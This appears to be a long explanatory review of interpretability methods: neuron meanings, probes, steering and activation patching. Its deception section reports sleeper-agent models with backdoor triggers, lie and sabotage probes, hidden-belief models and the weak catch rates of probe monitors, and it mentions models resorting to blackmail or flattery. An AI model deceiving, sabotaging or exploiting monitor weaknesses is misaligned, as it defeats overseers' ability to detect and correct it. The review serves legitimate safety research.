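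Recursive generalization and superposition imply different histories for a neuron. Under superposition, the network packs concepts together merely because they don't interfere, so a neuron can gain a new meaning unrelated to its old one. If the neuron grows by generalizing, saved copies of the network from earlier in training should show the steps in between. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original, messy architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them start responding to concepts related to the ones they already detected. He says recursive generalization has held up everywhere he has looked.

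But people who look for a connection are likely to find one. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which come from Italy. The example shows that a seemingly unrelated list can follow a hidden rule, but also how easily a clever reader can invent one. Bolukbasi and colleagues' judges saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for neurons.

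Some of Cammarata's cases are harder to dismiss in this way. In one large model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to some web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random characters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they contained "pr" words too. Decoding is mechanical, so its result doesn't depend on what the researcher hopes to find.

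Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated extra functions until he noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The software he was using had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. He argues that a neuron can look polysemantic because of a limitation in the tool, and that such limitations are common.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Most of the publicity concerned figures from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He also examined GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons OpenAI's automated project had labelled in 2023.

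| Year | Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that counted as interpretable by the most generous measure of machine-written explanations | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

As Mowshowitz points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and are measures of different things.

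A *pole* is one end of a neuron's range. In many recent models, including Qwen's, a neuron has two rows of input weights, g and u, where the classic neuron has one:

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Because u·h can be negative, the neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and each end, or pole, can have a different meaning. Counting poles separately is reasonable because the two have opposite effects on the residual stream. It is also a more lenient test than counting neurons, since a neuron that responds to legal language at one pole and cooking at the other counts as two units with one meaning each.

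The two GPT-2 XL figures measure different things, even though they come from the same model and chance would move a figure of 70% from 500 neurons by only about four points. In 2023, a neuron counted only if GPT-4 wrote an explanation that predicted its activations well, while in 2026 the test was whether it had one main meaning. A neuron that responds only to "Monday" has one meaning even if GPT-4 labels it "days of the week" and the label scores badly.

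The gap suggests that poor explanations and a crude score accounted for much of the failure in 2023. How much depends on what Cammarata counts as one meaning. He says the share of neurons with a single meaning varies with how many of the weak activations one includes, and with whether one groups together, for example, closely related idioms in two languages. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and these could be counted as part of the same meaning or as separate ones. In the small samples he has examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered.

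### The companion study

On 10 November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more systematic study of a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides its MLPs into experts as DeepSeek-V4 does. They described three ways neurons could have been hopeless to study: a neuron might have no identifiable role in the computation, the inputs that produce its extreme values might not fit any short description, or no description might be precise enough to predict its behaviour.

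They began by checking how much weak activations matter. As the model processed text, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token would have fallen from about 13.5% to about 12.8%.

This result is useful because weak activations are the most likely to look like noise. If they had carried much of the computation, describing only the strong ones would have missed much of what the model does. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so a behavior that occurs once in a million tokens could depend entirely on weak activations and hardly affect it.

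Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by function into *modes*. Using a kind of circuit tracing, they looked at which earlier neurons drove each activation and how it affected later ones. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

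Grouping by function changes what counts as a clean neuron, because texts that look unrelated count as one mode if the network treats them the same way. In the essay, Cammarata similarly suggests asking "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out" instead of which concept it stands for. That may well be the better question for understanding a network, but answering it cannot settle whether neurons are monosemantic in the older sense of standing for a single concept.

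For the last part of the study, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways.

A judge model read a neuron's description and decided whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing activating passages from random text. But random text seldom exposes a description that is too broad, as the GPT-2 XL explanations had already shown. For example, a neuron might respond only to "Monday" but be described as "days of the week". If 4% of random passages mention another day of the week, a judge that follows the description will still be right 98% of the time on an even mix of activating and random passages.

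Simulation is a more demanding test because the description must predict how strongly the neuron responds and at which tokens. The researchers removed a neuron's activations, which damages the model's predictions, and then filled in values that a model had predicted token by token from the description alone. In the range where the neuron is highly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired at all, so the share of the total damage may be lower. Like OpenAI's ablation score from 2023, the test measures the effect on the model itself.

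The agents could also use a description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This suggests that the description included the neuron's strongest trigger. It is little evidence that the description was complete, because one good trigger is enough to write such text.

Together, these tests are stronger evidence than the essay's percentages. They also address a complaint about the earlier labels, which often failed to identify the neurons that affected the output. The evidence is strongest for large activations in one model, and it comes from the company that proposed the hypothesis.

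### Objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the essay was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI…*, he thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

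The essay partly concedes this. Cammarata says that no single score should be relied on heavily, and that why meanings share a neuron matters more than how many do. This is a fair reply, because a neuron with three related meanings is much easier to work with than one with three arbitrary meanings. But the argument then depends on the claim that the meanings are related rather than on the percentages, and the evidence for that claim is mostly Cammarata's own inspection of neurons and their training histories.

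Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that their account is complete. In one deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could take part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use interpretability to show that a model is safe, because labels for individual neurons do not rule out a harmful computation made of harmless-looking parts.

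Cammarata answers that each explained neuron constrains the explanation of its neighbours, as in a crossword, so he expects a whole network to be easier to understand than an isolated part of it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, he also admits that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The digest also reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University sees the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

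Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since they measure different things. Knowing that a neuron responds to Colorado requires much less understanding than knowing how the model uses Colorado in every computation that involves it. Cammarata himself has said that some readers took his claims too far and that the news is not a full solution.

Several people in the dispute have something at stake. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and the company benefits if people believe that interpretability is tractable. Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from OpenAI employees, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks to acquire Goodfire or form a partnership with it. But the essay also undercuts a method that Goodfire had promoted, sparse autoencoders,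 which the company used in earlier work described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*. Nanda had also taken a position in December 2025, when he, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. None of this shows that anyone is wrong, but it makes tests by people outside Goodfire more valuable.

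Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, some superposition must remain elsewhere in the model. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, which has room for at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions. If most neurons write patterns with distinct meanings, many of those patterns must overlap. Someone who reads the residual stream instead of the neurons still has to pick out one direction among many that interfere with it.

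## Probes: testing activations for a property chosen in advance

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. They supply examples with and without the property, and training finds a direction that separates the two, so they don't have to guess which of many overlapping directions matters. Barez and colleagues place the peak of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many kinds of information in activations, from parts of speech to sentence length.

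### From labelled texts to a decision

To build a probe for French, researchers might collect a thousand French passages and a thousand in other languages, and label them 1 and 0. They run the model on every passage and store one activation from each, usually the residual-stream vector at a particular layer and token. They then fit a linear probe, which turns an activation h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

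Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until p is close to 1 for the French passages and close to 0 for the rest. The language model's weights don't change. The researchers then pick a threshold, often 0.5, and check the probe's decisions on passages they held back from training.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers and training ends with w = (1.2, 1.6) and b = −6:

| Activation h | w·h + b | p | Decision at 0.5 |
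|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 4 | 0.98 | French |
| (2, 2) | −0.4 | 0.40 | not French |
| (4, −3) | −6 | 0.002 | not French |

This w points the same way as the French direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and is twice as long, so the probe amounts to taking a dot product with that direction and applying a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the second passage would count as French too. A lower threshold catches more French text but also mislabels more non-French text as French. To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

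### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can score well because the activations represent the property, or because the probe has learned to work out the property from something simpler, such as the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much the probe's own learning contributes to its score. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*. This task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag everywhere, so "cat" might always have tag 17. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy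 on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe could memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Even the linear probe memorised a fair amount. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave better selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

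*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. In practice, the activations help the probe learn the random tags because they identify the word. Selectivity therefore depends on both, and a low value is a reason for caution more than proof that the property is missing.

Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored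 higher than the control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC depending on the model.

### Information that is present but unused

Even a highly selective probe only establishes that information is available in the activations. Later layers may ignore it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the information and watching what happened to the model. If a probe has found the direction w, the component of h along it can be subtracted:

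h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 2), the dot product is 2.8, so removing w's direction from h gives (2, 2) − 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.32, −0.24). The new vector's dot product with w is zero, so the probe can no longer use it to detect the property. But a second probe may detect the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until no linear probe was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

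They worked on the last layer of BERT, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

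Across the six properties the researchers studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT depended on the information. A probe could find the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Performance fell sharply when they removed part of speech. This took out 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions and could have removed other information too, but accuracy recovered to 97.3% when the researchers gave the model the correct part of speech and retrained its output step.

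BERT's input included the word it was predicting in these runs, which is why the starting accuracy is so high. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by just under one point, compared with a quarter of a point for removing random directions. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries at this stage. It may also have used them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. A model may also represent the same property in several places, as it may with refusal, so removing one copy might have no effect. A drop in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of one.

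### A board game in the activations

Some of the strongest results came from a setting where researchers knew exactly what there was to represent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they trap. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", with no board or rules. The model suggested a legal next move 99.99% of the time. A model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible openings still suggested legal moves almost perfectly in games with that opening, so it had not simply memorised games.

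They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error for probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but still about 26% of the time on the random network. The hidden layer alone could not explain the improvement, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

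Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed direction can stand for black throughout a game. When they relabelled the same boards as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

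Changing activations along the probes' directions also changed the model's predicted moves. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the residual stream to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the change and 0.10 with it. This is much better evidence than probe accuracy alone that the model uses its representation of the board. That representation doesn't explain everything the model does, however, because late in the game the model often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board.

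*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports training seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concludes that all of them learn the board's layout, so the result is not specific to one network. However, ordinary text lacks the complete and exact state that researchers can compute for every move in Othello.

### Maps and dates

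In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for locations and dates in the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained on text. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name. Because the probe outputs numbers instead of a probability, they scored it by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. With the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

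Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could predict places' locations well even if the model didn't represent their coordinates. If the model represents only that Lyon is in France, the probe can learn where France is from its training labels and put every French place in the middle of the country. To check for this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. The probes did worse on the missing country, though still much better than chance. They tended to put it in the right direction from the other countries but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model does represent coordinates.

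Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, makes the simpler explanation look stronger. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, which summarise which words tend to appear near each other in a large collection of text and do not change with context. Predicting coordinates from these alone gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors built for individual Wikipedia entries, which can distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.90 for the smallest Llama 2 model on the same places. Knowing only each place's country, and guessing the average position of that country's places, would have scored 0.96. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama 2's activations that a linear probe could use to identify the country, R² fell to 0.01 or less.

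Llama 2 still did better than the Wikipedia vectors, with a typical error of 758 km against 2,448 km, and it was somewhat better at ordering places within a country. There is also a reason to think the geometry is real. Names of nearby places occur together more often in text, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that simple word-embedding models trained on such statistics will arrange places in a curved sheet. So the activations contain a kind of map, but a probe's success does not show whether the model has anything more than a very good record of which words occur together.

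### Probing for truth

A probe for truth would be more useful than one for geography, because it might reveal that a model has written something it represents as false. But such a probe is usually trained on statements that people have labeled true or false, so this method is little help with questions that people cannot answer.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". From each activation, they subtracted the average for all statements with the same answer, so that the probe could not simply read off the last word. The probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training reduces

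[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should because exactly one of the statements is true. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, but if both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Averaged over ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test put a series of wrong answers before each question. One model began to imitate them, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

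A low value of the formula does not show that the direction represents truth, because the value would be just as low for any other property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair, such as being the answer a typical writer would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may not be the model's knowledge. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the better score.

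Probes trained with labels have had trouble too. Barenholtz cites Levinstein and Herrmann, among others, for the finding that truth probes fail to generalize in basic ways. Barez and colleagues, however, count a study by Marks and Tegmark among those that confirmed a probe's direction by intervening on the model. Both findings can hold, because a direction can affect how a model treats one set of statements and still be a poor guide to the truth of another set.

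### Detecting deception

Deception is harder to probe for than falsehood, because a model can say something false by mistake, without deceiving anyone. An early success came in work on *sleeper agents*, models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) took the average activation for exchanges such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" "Yes", subtracted the average for the same question answered "No", and used the difference as a probe. It separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the exchanges used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

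MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the trigger, which changed the activations so much that many different directions would have separated the two groups. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that it found the model's sense of danger. The result is encouraging for catching this kind of sleeper agent, but it is weaker evidence about a model that came to deceive people without anyone building the behaviour in.

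Later studies have largely tested whether deception probes still work in new settings. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, the study used one small model and twelve facts per subject, and the lies in all three subjects followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

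Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, changed the style of the text in eight ways and found that ordinary deception probes performed poorly. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on styles absent from that data to about 0.98. This weakness, at least, came from narrow training data, and developers can fix it if they anticipate the variation.

Deception may also not be a single property that one probe can detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by only 0.032 with their best universal probe, but by 0.108 when they picked the best probe for each type of deception. The 0.108 is an upper limit because they chose those probes after seeing the results, whereas someone monitoring a real system would have to know beforehand which type of deception to expect.

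*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two kinds of activation probe on 31 open models. When a prompt told or tempted the models to lie, the probes worked better on more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and used their written reasoning to check that they held those beliefs. Both kinds of probe performed much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with 82% balanced accuracy, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

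*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its probes caught sabotage better than any monitor that read only a model's actions, and they carried over well to tests very unlike their training data. But probes can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs, and the paper warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. The two studies tested different behaviour, so both sets of results may hold. Cooney's trained models, however, are closer to the case that worries safety researchers most, in which a model has a lasting reason to hide what it represents as true.

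### From diagnosis to monitoring

Probes are attractive as monitors because they need very little computation. The model has already computed the activations, so the only extra work is a dot product, whereas a second language model has to process the whole text again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, describes how probes went from a technique for studying models to a way to flag misuse, high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. Developers have also built probes that go beyond the simple linear form, including some that learn which tokens in a long conversation to weight most heavily.

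A high AUROC can give a false impression of how well a probe would work as a monitor, because a monitor has to use one threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. On a day with 100,000 harmless turns and 100 falsified runs, the first threshold would give 2,000 false alarms and catch about 57 runs, and the second would give 1,000 false alarms and catch about 19.

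"Reading the model's mind" only loosely describes what the probe in *AgentDecept* did. The agents ran on Gemini, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model that reread what the agents had done. The probe therefore detected how one model represents another's dishonest behaviour, and had no access to Gemini's own activations.

In some cases a simpler signal works as well as a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes for hallucination, or made-up answers, with the confidence of the model's output. Confidence was as good or better at detecting hallucinations in every model above 410 million parameters. But the probes could give a warning before the model had written anything, which matters if the answer is medical advice or code that will run immediately.

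### Steering with contrasting prompts

Researchers can also add a direction to the activations to try to change what the model does, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello. This is called steering. The usual recipe takes two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = average(h, wanted) − average(h, unwanted)

h̃ = h + αv

The number α sets how much of the vector is added to an activation. If the average activation is (1, 4) for requests that a model refuses and (3, 1) for requests it accepts, the vector towards refusal is (−2, 3). With α = 0.5, an activation of (3, 1) becomes (2, 2.5), halfway between the two averages.

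Steering is a crude method, but it works surprisingly often. Barez and colleagues report that it can reliably change refusal, helpfulness and style. Barenholtz notes that directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced how often the model resorted to blackmail or flattery. His static word vectors could separate stories by emotion nearly as well as one would hope a language model could, but they have no behaviour to steer, so they cannot account for the effect on Claude's behaviour.

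Steering is less dependable than detection, however. *Detection Without Correction* reports that steering did not reduce hallucination in any of the seven models tested, although probes could detect it. Like the vector for less toxic text, a steering vector may also fail outside the setting in which researchers found it, and Barez and colleagues warn that adding one can disturb several features at once. Researchers also tend to search for the most effective place to intervene. In their work on refusal, Arditi and colleagues (2024) tried many layers and token positions and kept the best vector, so we can infer little from the published effect about how well a vector from an arbitrary layer would work. Steering can also do nothing or backfire on individual prompts even when it improves the average over a test set.

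Successful steering is therefore good evidence that a direction influences a behaviour, but not that it represents the concept it is named after. Researchers also steer with directions from other sources, including sparse autoencoders, and compare the results using benchmarks such as AxBench.

### Someone has to ask the question first

A well-tested probe can show that a model's activations distinguish between the cases the probe's designers labelled, and an intervention can show that the distinction affects the model's behaviour. That is often enough for monitoring a specific property, but it is much less useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for. A developer could run a hundred probes on the same activation to check it for French, threats, lies and so on, but would learn nothing about a plan that nobody had thought to label.

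The Othello probes show that a probe's result can depend on how the property is defined. For a year, linear probes could not read whether a disc was black, which seemed to be a discovery about how the model represents the board. They succeeded only when researchers tested whether the disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. Ordinary probes can also return only a number or a single token. To address this limit, *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations.

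## Activation patching and circuits worked out by hand

Unlike probing, activation patching starts from the model's behaviour. Researchers choose two prompts that lead to different answers, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. If it changes a lot, the copied activation carried some of the difference between the prompts.

### Copying one activation across

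GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the GPT-2 family, usually favours "Mary" over "John" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If Mary gives the drink, "John" is the sensible continuation. A patching experiment on this pair of sentences takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence in which John gives the drink, and the researchers store its activations.
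2. In the corrupted run, it processes the sentence in which Mary gives the drink.
3. In the patched run, it processes Mary's sentence again, but the researchers overwrite one activation with the stored value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Researchers often measure the answer by the *logit difference*, D. A logit is the score a model gives to a token, and D here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The share of the difference that the patch restores is

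share restored = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

Suppose D is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. With invented results for three attention heads, the calculation looks like this:

| Patched head | D after patching | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | −2.4 | 0.1 |
| C | −3.6 | −0.1 |

Patching head A moves the answer halfway to its clean value, while patching head C moves it slightly further away. The fractions of the gap closed by patching each head need not add up to 1, because heads depend on one another. If head B takes head A's output as input, patching A changes B's activation too.

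Patching can find only the parts of the model that respond to a difference between the two prompts, which here is whether John or Mary gives the drink. The next word should be a name in both sentences, so a head that responds only to that has the same activation in both runs and gets a share of zero.

Researchers can also *ablate* a component by replacing its activation with zero, an average or the value from an unrelated prompt. This tests whether the model can still produce the answer without the component, while copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer.

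### A circuit for one kind of sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name in such sentences. They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They were looking for a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that together produce the behaviour.

Their circuit consists of attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 144. At each token, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head "attends" to the key's token, and the more of that token's information it copies into the current token's residual stream.

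Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 names. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Producing the right name is harder than ranking it above the other name. Its average probability was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the task.

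To find the heads responsible, the researchers developed *path patching*, which isolates one head's direct influence on another component. They took the head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names and passed it only along the direct route to the component they were studying, holding the other heads at their original values. They began with the heads that directly affected the output, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back through the model. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

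| Class | Heads | Role when John gives Mary a drink |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the token after the first "John", record which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first "John" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
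| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over much of the work if the name movers are missing |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the one that is left. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

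They also examined how the S-inhibition heads rule out John. These heads might pass on either the name to avoid or the position where that name first appeared. When the researchers patched in activations with the position reversed, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. When they reversed only the name's identity, the difference fell to 1.77. GPT-2 small therefore relies mainly on the name's position.

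### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit C in a model M. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is set to its average activation on sentences with three unrelated names. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, 3.56.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference.

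*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when they lose the same heads. For every set of heads K in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Suppose a model does the same job twice, in two parallel circuits, and researchers find only one. That one may be perfectly faithful, but removing its heads leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model carries on with the other. For the name circuit, the gap was small when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the logit difference they were trying to explain.

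*Minimality* requires every head to contribute something. For each head, there should be some set K of other heads such that, with K already removed, removing the head noticeably changes the result. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads missing, removing head 10 of layer 8 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

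A simpler circuit with 13 heads came even closer to the full model's performance, within 0.1. It left out the backup and negative name movers, among others, and did worse on the easier completeness tests. So a circuit can score well on faithfulness even when researchers have missed heads that matter.

The 87% also depends on the model's MLP blocks, which the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues kept them all running in these tests. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The circuit describes how attention heads move information between tokens, but the role of GPT-2 small's MLPs remained largely unexplained.

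Still, the circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model rules out repeated names, repeating Mary should make it favor the wrong name more often. When the researchers added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

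### Induction heads

The induction heads in this circuit are similar to ones researchers had already found in much smaller models. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. In general, if token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

The simplest version uses two heads. A previous token head stores, at each token, information about the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" contains the information that "Mrs" came just before. At the next "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position with that information and raises the logit of "Dursley". Because this works for any pair of tokens, researchers can identify induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they look for heads that attend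 to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise its logit.

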